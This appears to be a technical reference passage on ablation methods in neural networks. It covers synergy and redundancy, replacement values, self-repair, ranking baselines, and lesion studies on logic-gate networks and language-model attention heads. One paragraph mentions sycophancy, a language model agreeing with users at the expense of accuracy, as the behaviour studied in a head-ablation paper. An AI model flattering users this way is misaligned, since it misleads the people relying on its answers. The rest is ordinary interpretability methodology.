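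Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for such arrangements in GPT-2 small, an early language model. In one task, the model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They sorted the connections between the model's components into AND, OR and additive groups, then removed either one or two connections leading into the same component. Removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two in AND groups, but little damage in OR groups. In additive groups, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

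This is partly a check on the sorting, because the sorting itself used the effects of interventions. A more independent finding is that AND groups typically joined components with different functions, while OR groups almost always joined components with the same function, which suggests that the OR components were backups for each other. Additive groups contributed considerably more to the model's output than AND or OR groups did.

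The second sense of synergy can become confusing, as shown by a study of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) removed pairs of attention heads from Gemma-2-9B-it while the model played a person anxious to preserve harmony. They measured damage by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the intact and damaged models' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. They then divided the divergence from removing both heads by the sum of the divergences from removing each one alone.

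The researchers called three pairs, with ratios of 1.74, 1.51 and 1.43, synergistic. They called three others, with ratios of 0.28, 0.24 and 0.16, strongly redundant, and described the heads in them as backups that can substitute for one another. But the copies in the table above are perfect backups, and removing them together does far more damage than the sum of removing each alone, so backup heads should have ratios above 1.

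The low ratios do not fit the backup explanation for another reason. The larger of two damages is always at least half their sum, so a ratio below 0.5 means that removing both heads did less damage than removing the more important one alone. Removing the second head partly undid the effect of removing the first, which would happen if the two heads push the model's predictions in opposite directions.

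The high ratios may not show any interaction either. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift in the predictions. Suppose the shifts from removing two heads simply add. If the shifts are identical, removing both heads causes twice the shift and four times the divergence of removing one. That is twice the sum of the separate divergences, so the ratio is 2. If the shifts cancel out, the ratio is 0. Simple addition can therefore produce any ratio from 0 to 2, which covers all six pairs (a calculation made for this reference). The approximation should be reasonable because the divergences in these experiments were small, at most about 0.03. The ratios may show only whether removing each head shifts the predictions in similar or opposite directions.

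A single removal can be misleading too, because later parts of a model sometimes compensate for a missing head, which is known as self-repair.

### Dividing up the effects of interventions

Testing more combinations of removals helps to show the distinction, but the way researchers summarise the results can hide it again. One popular summary, the Shapley value from game theory, is the average difference a unit makes when added to every possible combination of the other units.

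Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, estimated Shapley values for the 256 experts in the language model Mixtral 8x7B. On school mathematics problems, removing one high-ranking expert lowered accuracy about as much as removing the 70 lowest-ranking ones. The model is clearly vulnerable to losing such an expert, but the study did not measure synergy. The expert could be hard to replace because of what it does with other experts or because of what it does alone.

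Shapley values cannot show whether units are synergistic or redundant. With two units, a unit's Shapley value is the average of the difference it makes with its partner present and with its partner absent. Those differences are 50 and 0 points for the exclusive-or readout, which is purely synergistic, and 0 and 50 points for the two copies, which are purely redundant. Every unit in both cases has a Shapley value of 25 points (calculated for this reference).

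Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, makes the same criticism of Shapley values and, as an alternative, replaces mutual information with causal power, the largest change in the average output that an experimenter can produce by setting a variable. The redundant power of two variables is the smaller of their separate powers, much as in the MMI rule. Unique and synergistic power follow by subtraction. The power is all unique for COPY and all synergistic for an exclusive-or of two independent fair bits, because setting one bit of the exclusive-or leaves its average output unchanged.

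In both hand-built networks, setting either hidden unit can change how often the output is 1 by up to 75 percentage points, and setting both can change it by 100. This method therefore gives networks A and B identical causal decompositions, with 0.75 redundant, 0.25 synergistic and nothing unique (again calculated for this reference), even though their informational synergy differs by 0.69 bits.

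Causal power is a limited guide to ablation damage because it measures how much an experimenter can change the output, not whether the output is correct, and it considers every possible setting of a unit rather than just its removal. It also adds to the confusion over names. If an OR gate's two inputs are nearly always 1, a researcher doing ablations would call these inputs backups, but Jansma classes most of their causal power as synergistic because changing the output generally requires setting both to 0.

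The method has not yet been tried on the units of a language model. Jansma's language-model example concerns words in the input. Adding "not bad" to the phrase "this movie is" had a synergistic effect on a model's rating of how positive the text was, while the effect of "really bad" came uniquely from "bad". Like PID, the method becomes impractical with many variables, and Jansma puts the limit at about five.

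### Is synergy fragile in general?

Two studies of simpler systems challenge the idea, also suggested by the word "fragile", that synergy is rare and that any disturbance will destroy it. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Dark Matter*, generated random systems and tested whether synergy or redundancy dominated in each. Synergy came to dominate as the systems grew. Among random Gaussian systems with eight variables, it took more than a thousand draws to find one in which redundancy dominated.

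If trained networks resemble these systems, synergy is everywhere in them, and having some would not make a unit special. We don't know whether they do. The researchers stress that evolution, for example, may favour redundancy because it protects against errors, and training could have a similar effect. They also found that models built only from pairwise relationships, including Gaussian ones, systematically underestimate synergy, and do so by more as the number of variables grows. A score based on pairs and correlations could therefore miss most of the synergy in a large network.

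Orio, Mediano and Rosas (2023), in *Dynamical noise can enhance high-order statistical structure in complex systems*, argue against what they call the misconception that synergy is fragile. They simulated cellular automata, in which each cell in a ring is on or off and a fixed rule sets its next state from its own current state and those of its two neighbours. They ran each rule on 17 cells for 800 steps, and at every step each cell had some probability of taking the opposite state to the one given by the rule.

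Under most rules, this noise steadily weakened the dependence among the cells. Under some, a moderate amount strengthened the dependence, and under others, the noise changed it from mostly redundant to mostly synergistic.

The details are less favourable to the paper's thesis. Wherever noise created new structure, that structure was redundant. Where synergy rose relative to redundancy, the total amount of structure did not grow, so the noise had probably destroyed redundancy and left the synergy behind. Rules that combined their inputs more synergistically, particularly those with more exclusive-or operations, tended to be disturbed by lower levels of noise. Rule 60, which is highly synergistic, lost its structure as the noise increased.

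This kind of noise also differs from ablation, which keeps a unit off for the whole test. The noise affects cells at random, and the rule keeps operating on them afterwards, so a pattern can re-form.

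## How units are knocked out and the damage measured

An experimenter who disables a unit must replace its output with another value, because later layers use that output in their computations. The same unit can look vital or unimportant depending on the replacement. The apparent damage also depends on how the experimenter measures it and how the rest of the network responds.

### Four ways to disable a unit

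The simplest replacement for a unit's output is zero. Another is the unit's average output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its mean and its variation around the mean. Zeroing removes both, while mean replacement removes only the variation.

In an example made for this reference, a unit always outputs 10. The next layer adds this to a signal of +1 or −1, subtracts 10 and outputs "yes" if the result is positive and "no" otherwise. In the intact network, the result equals the signal, so every output is correct. Setting the unit to zero makes the result −9 or −11, so the network always outputs "no" and is right half the time if the two signals are equally common. Replacing the unit's output with its mean changes nothing, because the mean is also 10. The unit therefore looks important only when it is zeroed. Because its output never varies, it carries no information and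 has zero synergy, so the damage from zeroing cannot come from lost information.

Zero can also be a value that the later layers never received in training. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) notes that an unusual zero can act as a strong signal. A head's output vector is almost never all zeros, but many neurons output exactly zero for a large share of inputs, which may be why *On the importance of single directions for generalization* found zeroing less damaging than mean replacement in image-recognition networks.

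Zeroing a head is also easy to get wrong in code. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, describes an existing program that zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads. In GPT-2 small, the program's damage scores had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.06), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

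Mean replacement avoids the problem with constant outputs, but the mean can also be a value the unit never produces, such as 5 for a unit that outputs either 0 or 10. The inputs used to compute the average also affect which information survives. If every prompt calls for a name, a head's signal that a name comes next is constant, so mean replacement leaves it in place. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts this as an advantage for researchers who want to isolate one narrow task.

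A third option, resampling, replaces the unit's output with its output on another input. The replacement is always a value the unit can produce, but it carries information about the wrong input. A head that normally promotes "Mary" might promote a name from a different sentence, so the damage comes from both removing true information and adding false information.

The fourth method adds random noise to the unit's weights. The unit keeps running but its output is distorted, so the method removes no definite amount of information, and the damage depends on the noise level. Noise of a fixed size also disturbs the model more when the head is more active, because a head's output weights multiply the vector it has computed. If that vector is twice as long, the same noise in those weights disturbs the model twice as much.

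*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two causes of damage: deleting information about the input and inserting a misleading signal, which the paper calls spoofing. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant replacement that does the least damage. In tests on GPT-2 small, where the task was to choose the right name in the sentences about Mary and John, the best constant for the median component did 11% as much damage as zeroing, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean replacement. Since the constant withholds all information about the input, they attribute the extra damage from the other methods to spoofing. A ranking that predicts damage under zeroing may therefore pick out units whose removal sends a misleading signal to later layers, rather than units whose information is necessary for the task.

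### Removing units one after another

Most tests of a ranking use cumulative ablation. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) uses a typical procedure. It ranks all the heads once, zeroes the top 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on until none is left, and measures performance at each step. It then compares the results with those from five random orders. Heads stay removed from one step to the next, so removing one vital head early in a random order can lower the rest of that curve. Five orders give only a rough estimate of what chance would produce.

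*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares curves by the area under each one, which is small if performance falls early. Curves with different shapes can have the same area. For example, the area is the same for a network that immediately drops to half its performance and stays there as for one that works perfectly until half its units are gone and then fails completely.

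More seriously, a fixed ranking can understate how much the network depends on synergy, because its scores describe the intact network. Suppose eight units form four pairs, and each pair provides about 1 bit that is available only from both partners together. Removing one unit from each pair destroys all four pairs' information, about 4 bits, in four steps. But partners have the same synergy score, so a fixed synergy ranking tends to place them next to each other. Every second removal then takes a unit that is already useless, and four steps destroy only about 2 bits (calculated for this reference).

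Redundant units have the opposite problem. After one of two copies is removed, only the other carries their information, but its old score still marks it as redundant. Recomputing the scores after every removal would fix both errors, but in a large model this would require recording activity and scoring tens of thousands of pairs again at each step.

### Measuring loss and measuring change

A fall in task accuracy is clearly a loss, but accuracy can miss damage when scores are very low or very high. Huang found that GPT-2 small got 0% of simple additions right, so no ablation could lower its score. The model scored 99.5% on a word-copying task, where an ablation could make it much less confident without changing its answers. The log-probability of the correct answer, which rises and falls with the model's confidence in that answer, showed differences on both tasks.

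Neither measure works for a prompt that asks for a poem, because there is no single correct answer. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues therefore used behaviour divergence for their open-ended prompts. The intact model first writes a response of $T$ tokens. At every position $t$, both models then receive the same text so far, and the researchers compare the probability $p_t(x)$ that the intact model gives each possible next token $x$ with the ablated model's probability $q_t(x)$:

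$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_x p_t(x)\,\log\frac{p_t(x)}{q_t(x)}$$

Giving both models the same text prevents one early difference from sending the two responses in different directions and inflating every later comparison.

Behaviour divergence measures any change in the model's output, whether harmful or not. Suppose the intact model gives a right and a wrong answer a 50% probability each. One ablation raises the right answer to 80%, and another lowers it to 20%. Both produce a divergence of 0.32 bits (calculated for this reference), although the first improved the model. Replacing a word with an equally good synonym also counts as divergence. A high value therefore shows that the removed units affect the model's output, but only a measure based on correct answers can show that the model got worse.

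### Self-repair

Self-repair, in which later components partly compensate for a missing one, first drew attention in GPT-2 small, where backup heads made up for the loss of a task's main heads. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in a model with 7 billion parameters in *The Hydra Effect*, using 1,209 prompts that called for a fact. They replaced one layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts and measured how much each later layer raised or lowered the logit of the model's preferred next token, meaning the token's raw score before conversion to a probability.

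After an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often raised the preferred token's logit by more than before. Late blocks of neurons, which normally lower this logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two effects together made up for about 70% of the loss. This self-repair occurred even though the model's developers had trained it without dropout, which one earlier theory had proposed as the cause.

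Self-repair makes replaceable units look unimportant. If a head adds 1.0 to the logit of the right answer and later components restore 0.7 when it is removed, removing it lowers the logit by only 0.3. Removing another head that adds 0.5 and has no replacement lowers the logit by 0.5, so that head appears more important, although it contributes half as much. McGrath and colleagues warn that a small ablation effect does not show that a component is unimportant, and that networks may be most likely to compensate for the loss of important components.

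In the sentences about Mary and John, GPT-2 small favours the right name by 2.57 logits on average. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three main heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals.

Gong and colleagues also prove that no score based on single units in the intact network can always distinguish a dormant backup from a useless unit. Their method removes the main heads first and ranks the others by how much their ablation effects grow. It places a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact network. The proof does not directly cover synergy scores, which use pairs of units. But a backup whose activity duplicates a main head's would count as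 redundant, so it would rank towards the bottom of a synergy–redundancy ranking.

Researchers disagree about whether backups switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating components are active all along, as counterweights that push against a signal in proportion to its strength. Removing the signal also removes the push against it, which looks like repair. To test this, they gradually weakened the signal in four models that were judging whether statements were true. A backup that switches on should respond suddenly at some point, but 68 of 81 downstream components responded roughly linearly, and 52 of these were counterweights. On this account, zeroing, mean replacement and resampling are different doses of one intervention, so the amount of apparent repair depends partly on the method.

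Undamaged models show a similar opposition. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's output in five of seven model families, and that a layer cancels less when the previous layer contributes less. But GPT-2 lacks this pattern, so the pattern cannot explain GPT-2's backup heads.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each kind of compensation contributes. When they removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Heads that normally suppress the predicted name contributed 0.32 logits by suppressing it less, and all the other heads and neuron blocks contributed 0.51. Most of the remainder came from a rescaling step before the output. The 0.51 is a net figure, so it could include both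 backups and further counterweights.

They also found less self-repair in larger models. After ablations that removed 0.5 logits of support for the right name, a model with 410 million parameters restored all of it, while about 0.38 of the loss remained in one with 12 billion. The same direct damage can therefore look harmless in one model and serious in another. Disturbing the weights does not avoid the problem either. When Gupta and colleagues crudely rounded the weights of ten heads in the smaller model, those heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the output fell by only 0.54.

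The amount of self-repair can change within one model. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair for one GPT-2 head grew steadily during fine-tuning, then changed abruptly.

Self-repair is another reason why low redundancy, rather than high synergy, could explain the damage in the language-model experiments, because units with little redundancy may have no replacement.

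### What a ranking has to beat

Removing enough units damages any network, so a performance curve is hard to interpret without a baseline. The usual baseline is a random removal order, which shows whether the ranking does better than chance. For a fair comparison, the random set should resemble the chosen one. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, match the number of components and their types. *Thought Anchors* (2025) also matches layers, using as many control heads as ranked heads from each layer, because the heads under study were more common in late layers.

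Huang used both kinds of control, chose the heads on one half of the data, and tested them on the other half. Removing one of the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for heads from the same layers.

Proca and colleagues compared removing the most synergistic neurons first with removing the least synergistic first. This usually produces a wider gap in performance than a comparison with a random order, but the gap can appear even when the top-ranked units are no more important than average, if the lowest-ranked units are idle. Adding a random order to the comparison shows whether the gap comes from the top-ranked units, the lowest-ranked units, or both.

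If removing units in order of their score does more damage than removing them in either random or reverse order, the score contains some information about importance, but many simple scores would pass that test. The average size of a unit's output is the easiest one to try. If removing the most active units first does as much damage as removing the most synergistic first, the experiment gives little reason to attribute the damage to synergy.

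Gradient-based scores are another competing way to rank units. A gradient measures how much the output changes when a unit's value changes slightly. Multiplying it by the change in value that an ablation would make gives an estimate of the damage without removing the unit. Li and Janson caution that gradients are local, so a unit can have almost no effect when its value changes slightly but a large effect when it is removed. Li and Subramani found a correlation of only 0.36 between the scores of a gradient-based method and a closely related one, so outperforming one such ranking does not mean outperforming them all.

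Rankings designed for a particular task are harder to beat. One example is Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), which Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) introduced in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*. It is designed to find heads that retrieve facts from a long text when the question and the relevant passage share no wording. For example, a head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and promote the name "Yuki" as the answer. Older scores measure how much a head attends to the right passage. LOCOS measures how much the head's output from that passage raises the logit of the correct answer, then subtracts the average contribution from an equally long stretch of the remaining text.

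The researchers tested the ranking with a form of mean replacement, in which they held constant the vector that determines which tokens a head attends to. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on 800 questions not used to produce the ranking. ROUGE-L measures how closely the model's answer overlaps with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The intact model scored 0.401.

| Heads removed from Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L afterwards |
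|---|---|
| Top 5 by LOCOS | 0.321 |
| Top 50 by LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Top 50 by the best older score | 0.292 |
| Random heads, at all numbers tested | 0.358–0.402 |

The damage was also selective. Performance on arithmetic and on facts learned in training stayed near its original level, while accuracy on another test of combining facts from a long text fell from 0.55 to 0.08. Ablation is not always this selective. With one of their two scoring methods, Li and Subramani found that performance on a task fell almost as much when they removed components chosen for another task as when they removed those chosen for the task itself, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points.

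LOCOS has an advantage over synergy because its score uses the correct answer, so removing the heads it selects might lower performance almost by definition. To test this, Gema and colleagues removed other heads that also contributed strongly to the correct answer, but whose contribution came mainly from irrelevant parts of the text. Performance hardly changed. On two other long-text benchmarks, however, removing the top 50 LOCOS heads did the most damage in only six of twelve combinations of model and benchmark. In a few of the twelve, removing the heads chosen by an older score slightly improved accuracy, which behaviour divergence would have counted in the same way as damage.

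Gema and colleagues did not include a synergy ranking in their comparison. If synergy matched LOCOS without using the answers, that would be strong evidence that synergy is a useful predictor. If the two rankings chose mostly the same heads, researchers would still need to separate them. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) separates two other head scores by excluding the top 2% of heads on one score before ranking the rest by the other. The same step would show whether high-synergy heads still matter when the ranking excludes the most active heads or those with the highest LOCOS scores.

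Even a ranking that passes all these comparisons would not show what its units do. Quirke (2026), in *Ablation-Reversible Heads Don't Transfer*, examined heads that seemed to perform a particular computation. Removing the heads disrupted the computation, their activity encoded it, and restoring them brought it back. But when Quirke copied their activity into a different prompt, the computation often did not carry over.

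## Lesions in small networks trained on logic gates

Proca and colleagues tested their synergy score on logic gates because anyone can work out exactly what information a gate requires. The table shows the two gates they used.

| Inputs | COPY | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

A network can solve COPY from the first input alone, but it has to combine both inputs to solve exclusive-or. If high-synergy neurons combine them, lesioning those neurons should reduce performance more in an exclusive-or network than in a COPY network.

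The networks first appeared in a master's thesis, *Jack of All Trades, or Master of One* (Proca, 2021), which limited the layers to ten neurons because decomposing the information from more sources takes too much computation. The 2022 preprint of the paper and its 2024 journal version added the lesions.

### Removing neurons in two orders

After scoring the neurons of a trained network, the researchers set the neurons' outputs to zero step by step, starting with the most synergistic in each layer, and measured performance along the way. They also did this starting with the least synergistic neurons. They don't make clear whether they lesioned a neuron in both layers at each step or lesioned one layer at a time.

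Zero is a reasonable replacement value here. These neurons output zero whenever they are inactive, so the next layer usually received zeros from them during training too. The exception is a neuron that is active for all four inputs.

The order of removal can only affect performance partway through, because every order starts with the intact network and ends with a whole hidden layer silent. At that point the network gives the same output for all four possible inputs, which is correct for two of them. In the preprint, Proca and colleagues plot performance on a scale from 0.5 to 1.0, which suggests that they measured accuracy. If so, a single network's score can only change in steps of 25 percentage points, and a lesion that weakens a correct answer without reversing it doesn't change the score.

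### What the lesions did

Removing the most synergistic neurons first lowered performance more than removing the least synergistic first, especially in networks trained on exclusive-or. The researchers plot average performance as curves but give no accuracies in the text, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

In the hand-built network A, the more important neuron had no synergy, which left open whether trained networks also depend on such neurons. If they often did, removing the least synergistic neurons first would have been the more damaging order. It was the less damaging one, so the trained networks probably did not rely mainly on neurons of this kind.

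The researchers compared the two orders with paired t tests, which check whether the difference between two measurements on the same network is consistently above or below zero. The most significant differences reached p < 0.0001. They made many comparisons, so they also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

The number of networks is slightly unclear because the methods section describes 10 per setting, each with different random starting weights, but the figure captions give n = 20. The 20 probably includes measurements for two removal orders in each of 10 networks, so each lesion test would be based on ten paired differences. Ten networks per setting also fits another experiment in the paper, where six pairs of tasks would give the stated n = 60.

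These tests compare the two orders within one task. The paper describes no test of whether the gap between the orders is larger for exclusive-or than for COPY, so the claim that it is larger is based on how the curves look.

The main result held in networks with twenty neurons per layer, where the most significant differences again reached p < 0.0001. Repeating the analysis with $I_{\min}$ as the redundancy measure gave the same result in both sizes of network, although the differences reached only p < 0.01 with ten neurons per layer. The larger networks are the stronger replication because the researchers had to train them from scratch. Changing the redundancy measure only changes the order in which neurons are removed, and the two measures may rank the neurons similarly.

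### Training with dropout

Dropout switches off each neuron with a fixed probability $p$ on each training pass. Unlike a lesioned neuron, a dropped neuron may return on the next pass, and the network can adjust its weights to compensate. The researchers trained networks with $p$ = 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and show lesion results for 0 and 0.5. They did not use dropout when testing the lesions.

In both tasks, dropout significantly increased the hidden layers' redundancy as a share of the mutual information. The researchers attribute this to the network having to keep important information in several neurons, because it may lose any neuron at any moment.

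Dropout also reduced the redundancy and synergy that the two inputs had about the first hidden layer in COPY networks, but left both about the same in exclusive-or networks. The researchers attribute the reduction to the loss of information about the second input, which COPY does not need.

The MMI rule would produce this pattern even if the COPY networks had never combined their inputs. If the first hidden layer simply registers both inputs, the rule assigns them 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, as in the example of two independent bits whose target is the pair itself. If the layer registers only the first input, both are zero (calculated for this reference).

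Networks trained with dropout withstood lesions better and could lose more of their least synergistic neurons before performance fell. COPY networks could even lose their most synergistic neurons without harm until more than half were gone. But exclusive-or networks still got worse quickly when they lost their most synergistic neurons, and much more slowly when they lost their least synergistic ones.

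Proca and colleagues credit redundancy for the added resistance, but dropout also trains a network directly to work with missing neurons. With $p$ = 0.5, a layer of ten loses five neurons on average at each training step, and six or more 38% of the time (calculated for this reference). A COPY network that works with over half its neurons missing therefore often had to do so in training. Its later weights may have adapted to the gaps, whether or not the remaining neurons hold redundant copies. But the exclusive-or networks had the same training and remained sensitive to losing neurons, so dropout training cannot explain the difference between the tasks.

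The COPY result is also a weak test of what happens when a network loses synergistic neurons. The researchers report that dropout left COPY networks with fewer of them. Neurons are removed solely in order of rank, so some are removed first even if none has much synergy.

### Comparing the two tasks

The contrast between COPY and exclusive-or is the most informative part of the experiment. Within one task, the top-ranked neurons could be important for many reasons unrelated to synergy. But the networks for both tasks had the same architecture, and the researchers scored and lesioned them in the same way. If the procedure just favoured neurons that were important in general, the gap between the removal orders should be similar in both tasks. A larger gap for exclusive-or suggests a connection with what that task requires.

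However, exclusive-or is also a harder task than COPY. COPY needs only one neuron in each hidden layer, while exclusive-or needs at least two in one of the layers. With one neuron per layer, the output can only rise or only fall as a weighted sum of the inputs increases, so it cannot separate matching inputs from differing ones. A COPY network with ten neurons per layer therefore has more spare neurons than an exclusive-or network of the same size.

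Testing a third task, AND, would help separate these explanations, because AND requires both inputs but can be computed with one neuron per layer. If high-synergy neurons mattered much more in AND networks than in COPY networks, that would suggest their importance comes from the need to combine inputs rather than from the number of neurons the task requires.

The choice of target could also produce a contrast between the COPY and exclusive-or networks. The score measures information about the next layer, which in a COPY network may include information about the irrelevant second input. A neuron in the first hidden layer can then score highly by helping to pass on information that the network never uses. In an exclusive-or network, both inputs are relevant, so information about the next layer is more likely to matter for the answer. Plain mutual information with the next layer might therefore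 also predict damage better for exclusive-or than for COPY.

The hidden neurons of a COPY network can also have synergy. Proca and colleagues say that COPY involves none, but this is only necessarily true of the gate's inputs and output. Suppose one hidden neuron is active only for the input (1,0), another is active only for (1,1), and the output is their sum. This network computes COPY, yet the two neurons have 0.69 bits of synergy about the answer, and removing either lowers accuracy by 25 points. Both values, calculated for this reference, match those of network B, the hand-built exclusive-or network with two synergistic neurons.

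### Three explanations for the damage

Proca and colleagues suggest three reasons why losing synergistic neurons does more damage, and note that more than one may apply:

- Synergistic neurons may encode more information collectively than other neurons encode individually.
- The network may need this information to integrate several sources.
- The information may be more vulnerable, because disrupting one neuron can alter what a whole group carries.

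They leave it to future work to find out how much each reason contributes.

If the amount of information explains the damage, neurons with equally large amounts of unique information should be just as important. If the need for integration explains it, the effect should depend on the task, as it seemed to here. If vulnerability alone explains it, damage should occur in any network that relies on synergistic neurons, including a COPY network like the one just described.

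In a preprint sentence that the journal version omits, Proca and colleagues reasoned that exclusive-or networks stayed sensitive after dropout because the task requires integration and removing some of the sources destroys the synergy between them. The argument is incomplete, because an exclusive-or network can be both synergistic and robust. For example, a layer could have five neurons active only for (1,0) and five active only for (0,1), with an output of 1 whenever any of them is active. Removing any four neurons would do no damage, because at least one of each kind would remain. Yet every neuron would have an average synergy of 0.38 bits with the others (calculated for this reference). The trained networks' sensitivity therefore reflects the solutions that training found and is not an inevitable result of the task.

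The paper's other experiments support a link between synergy and integration, but they include no lesions. In Animal-AI, a simulated 3D environment, agents had to find a reward by applying a logic gate to the types of barrier around them. Synergy rose when the agents moved from a two-input exclusive-or to a three-input version, even though they did not fully master it. Synergy did not rise when only the distance to the reward increased. The researchers also trained networks on pairs of decision-making tasks from NeuroGym, a collection based on neuroscience experiments. When training mixed the two tasks, networks had more synergy if the tasks used different sets of inputs than if they shared one set. These results show that synergy is higher under some task demands, but not that the networks would perform worse without it.

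### Missing comparisons

Neither the paper nor the captions of its supplementary figures mention a random removal order. Without that baseline, the gap could come from idle neurons at the bottom of the ranking rather than from important ones at the top. The paper also mentions no comparison between high- and low-synergy neurons with similar activity.

There is also no ranking by unique information, although a lesion destroys unique information as well as synergy. Such a ranking is particularly worth trying in these networks because Proca concluded in the earlier thesis that neural networks compress synergistic and redundant information into unique information and into forms that involve fewer neurons. Unique information could therefore be a large part of what the networks use.

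Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, warn that inferring causal contributions from lesions is conceptually powerful but methodologically difficult. Researchers can avoid some of the difficulties in networks this small. Two hidden layers of ten neurons have $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations of intact and removed neurons, and each combination needs testing on only four inputs. Researchers could test them all, measure how much each neuron matters in every combination of the others, and see whether synergy predicts this better than activity or unique information.

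## Ablating heads and experts in language models

Every combination of units could be tested in the logic-gate networks, but a language model has too many units for that, so Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used the synergy–redundancy rank to choose which ones to disturb. They studied attention heads in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite Chat. Their published map of Gemma 3 shows the 4-billion-parameter version. The methods section gives only the family names of the Llama and Qwen models.

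### The synergistic core

The units ranked highest for synergy are mostly in the middle layers, while redundancy dominates in the early and late layers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call this high-ranking group the synergistic core. Riedl and Rosas regard the pattern as a general property of trained transformers because it appears in experts as well as heads, although the evidence on experts comes from one model.

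In Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the pattern is absent from copies saved early in training and appears in later ones. The architecture alone therefore does not explain why the highest ranks are in the middle.

This does not show that training increased synergy. Some head always ranks first, even in an untrained network, so a change in the pattern of ranks only shows that the high ranks moved to different heads. Differences in the text may also have contributed to the change. An untrained model produces nearly random tokens, so if each saved copy generated its own text, the heads in the early copies were responding to those tokens rather than to normal text. Running every copy on the same text would separate changes in the heads from changes in the text.

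The researchers also compared two networks of units, one linked by pairwise synergy and the other by pairwise redundancy. The redundancy network is modular, with strong links within clusters and weak links between them. The synergy network is efficient, with short paths between units. The researchers report the same contrast in the brain, where Luppi and colleagues linked redundant interactions to modular sensorimotor processing.

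The MMI formula alone could produce much of this contrast. Heads have high redundancy only if they predict each other, so related heads form clusters. Unrelated heads can have high synergy just by being steady, so steady heads would have direct links throughout the model. The related brain research also used an MMI solver, so part of the resemblance may come from the method.

### Removing units in order of rank

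In the removal experiment, the researchers disabled units one after another, starting with the highest synergy–redundancy rank, and measured behaviour divergence on text written by the intact model. They compared this with five runs in random order. In all four models, disabling units in synergy order changed the predictions more than disabling them in random order.

In a single model, the curve for an arbitrary order would lie above all five random runs at a given point one time in six. In four unrelated models, this would happen in all four only about once in 1,300 times (calculated for this reference). If the synergy curve lies above every random run in each model, luck is a poor explanation, but a systematic difference other than synergy could still explain the result. For example, the synergy order concentrates the early removals in the middle layers, while a random order spreads them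 over the whole model.

A single failure and a slight loss of confidence throughout a response can also produce the same average divergence. Suppose the intact model is certain of every token in a 100-token response. If the ablated model gives one of those tokens a probability of about one in a million and predicts the rest perfectly, the average divergence is 0.2 bits. It is also 0.2 bits if the ablated model gives every token a probability of 87% (calculated for this reference).

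The experiment appears to use the same 60 prompts that produced the ranking. Huang avoided such an overlap by splitting the data. The overlap is less serious here because the synergy score is calculated without the model's predictions, but the ranking might still be specific to those prompts.

A bigger gap is that the researchers did not remove the most redundant, lowest-ranked units first, so it is unclear whether importance rises steadily with rank. Doing so might cause more damage than removing units in a random order. If so, units at both ends of the ranking would matter more than those in between, and high synergy could not be the whole explanation. This is plausible because many of the lowest-ranked units are in the early layers, whose output every later layer depends on.

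### Adding noise

A second experiment did include redundant units. The researchers added Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve) to the weights of the 25% of units with the highest synergy. In other trials, they added noise to redundant units or to randomly chosen ones. They then tested the models on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems.

Adding noise to the redundant units did the least harm, and the researchers call the damage from disturbing the synergistic units disproportionate. They report the accuracies only in a figure. Because MATH problems have correct answers, this experiment shows that the models got worse, not just that their outputs changed. It also tests the ranking on material other than the 60 prompts.

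Adding noise has a practical advantage over removing heads when the group is this large. A model that lost a quarter of its heads might solve no problems, whichever quarter it lost. Mild noise can leave the model enough ability for its score to depend on which group was disrupted.

The effect of noise depends on which of an attention head's weights receive it. A head uses query and key weights to choose which earlier tokens to attend to, value weights to extract information from them, and output weights to pass that information on. Noise in the query weights makes the head attend to the wrong tokens, while noise in the output weights distorts the information it passes on. In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, several heads share each set of key and value weights, so noise in those weights would also affect heads outside the chosen group. The paper's methods section defines behaviour divergence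 in detail but does not describe the noise procedure, including which weights received noise and how strong it was.

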